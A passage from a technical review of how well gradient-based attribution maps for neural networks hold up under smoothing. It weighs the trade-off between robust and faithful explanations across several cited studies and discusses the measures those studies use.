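In the max example, the model's output switches from x₁ to x₂ between (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), so a faithful gradient map has to switch too. A map that assigns about 0.5 to each input is more stable, but it misrepresents the model's local behaviour at both points.

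Smoothing a model only to compute explanations makes them less faithful to the original model, which still makes the predictions. With β = 10, the Softplus map at the first point is 0.67 away from the correct one. If the developer also uses the smoothed model for predictions, as when smoothing is part of training, the map is exactly right, but the model's output changes.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) similarly argue that a robust model already gives robust explanations. For a model that isn't robust, averaging it with a kernel (as SmoothGrad does with Gaussian noise) makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures. The claim about robust models depends on what counts as robust,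 since the attribution map of a 1-Lipschitz model such as max(x₁, x₂) can still reverse.

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) argued in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* that more robust saliency maps give less accurate explanations. They did so before Tan and Tian, who describe themselves as the first to introduce the trade-off. Ye and Farnia later measured a related loss under Gaussian noise.

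Some smoothing can improve faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines a robust version of infidelity as the largest error an explanation makes at any input near the original. If the explanation changes much faster than the model does, it must be badly wrong at some nearby input, because two very different maps cannot both fit a model that has hardly changed. Smoothing the explanation until it changes only as fast as the model can therefore reduce the error, but smoothing it further hides real changes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should generally help to uncover faithful ones. That seems too optimistic for a model like max, where the steadiest map is the least informative.

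### Measuring faithfulness

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure how much is lost by explaining a smoothed stand-in for a network instead of the network itself. They compare the amount of fine detail in the stand-in's map with the amount in the original gradient map. The difference, which they call the explanation gap, grows as smoothing removes more detail. They propose instead training the network with a smooth version of ReLU, which gives simpler gradient maps without a stand-in. However, the gap compares only one summary number per map, so two maps that highlight different objects could have a gap of zero.

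The evidence on training-based defences is more limited. Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with a blur inside the network. They report that their method kept maps faithful according to ROAD, which removes highly scored pixels and checks how much the model's predictions worsen. In their study, 65 participants also rated the maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but people can judge only whether a map looks convincing, and a convincing map can still misdescribe the model.

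In the same experiments, adversarial training made maps steadier under input noise but worsened relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the model's outputs. The team interprets this as a hidden drawback of the training, but it could also be an effect of the division. If training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the outputs to a quarter, the ratio doubles even though the map is steadier. The blur improved the ratio, but never to the level of the ordinary network, and lowered accuracy on Imagenette by another four points.

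Measured faithfulness can also depend on which test a researcher picks. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) finds that its stabilised maps do slightly worse than the originals on some traditional tests and significantly better on tests that add noise. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that every faithfulness test is a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and that validating these proxies is still an open problem.

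A developer also cannot infer faithfulness from other good properties. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained image models to rely on the intended object instead of a planted shortcut. One training method made the models more robust to changes in the shortcut but made their explanations less faithful. This is robustness of predictions rather than of attribution maps, but robust maps probably don't guarantee faithfulness either.

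How much faithfulness an explanation can lose depends on its use. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), an auditor needs a faithful explanation however complex it is, because small breaches of the rules may be hidden in the details. A more stable attribution map that averages out such details would not suit an auditor.
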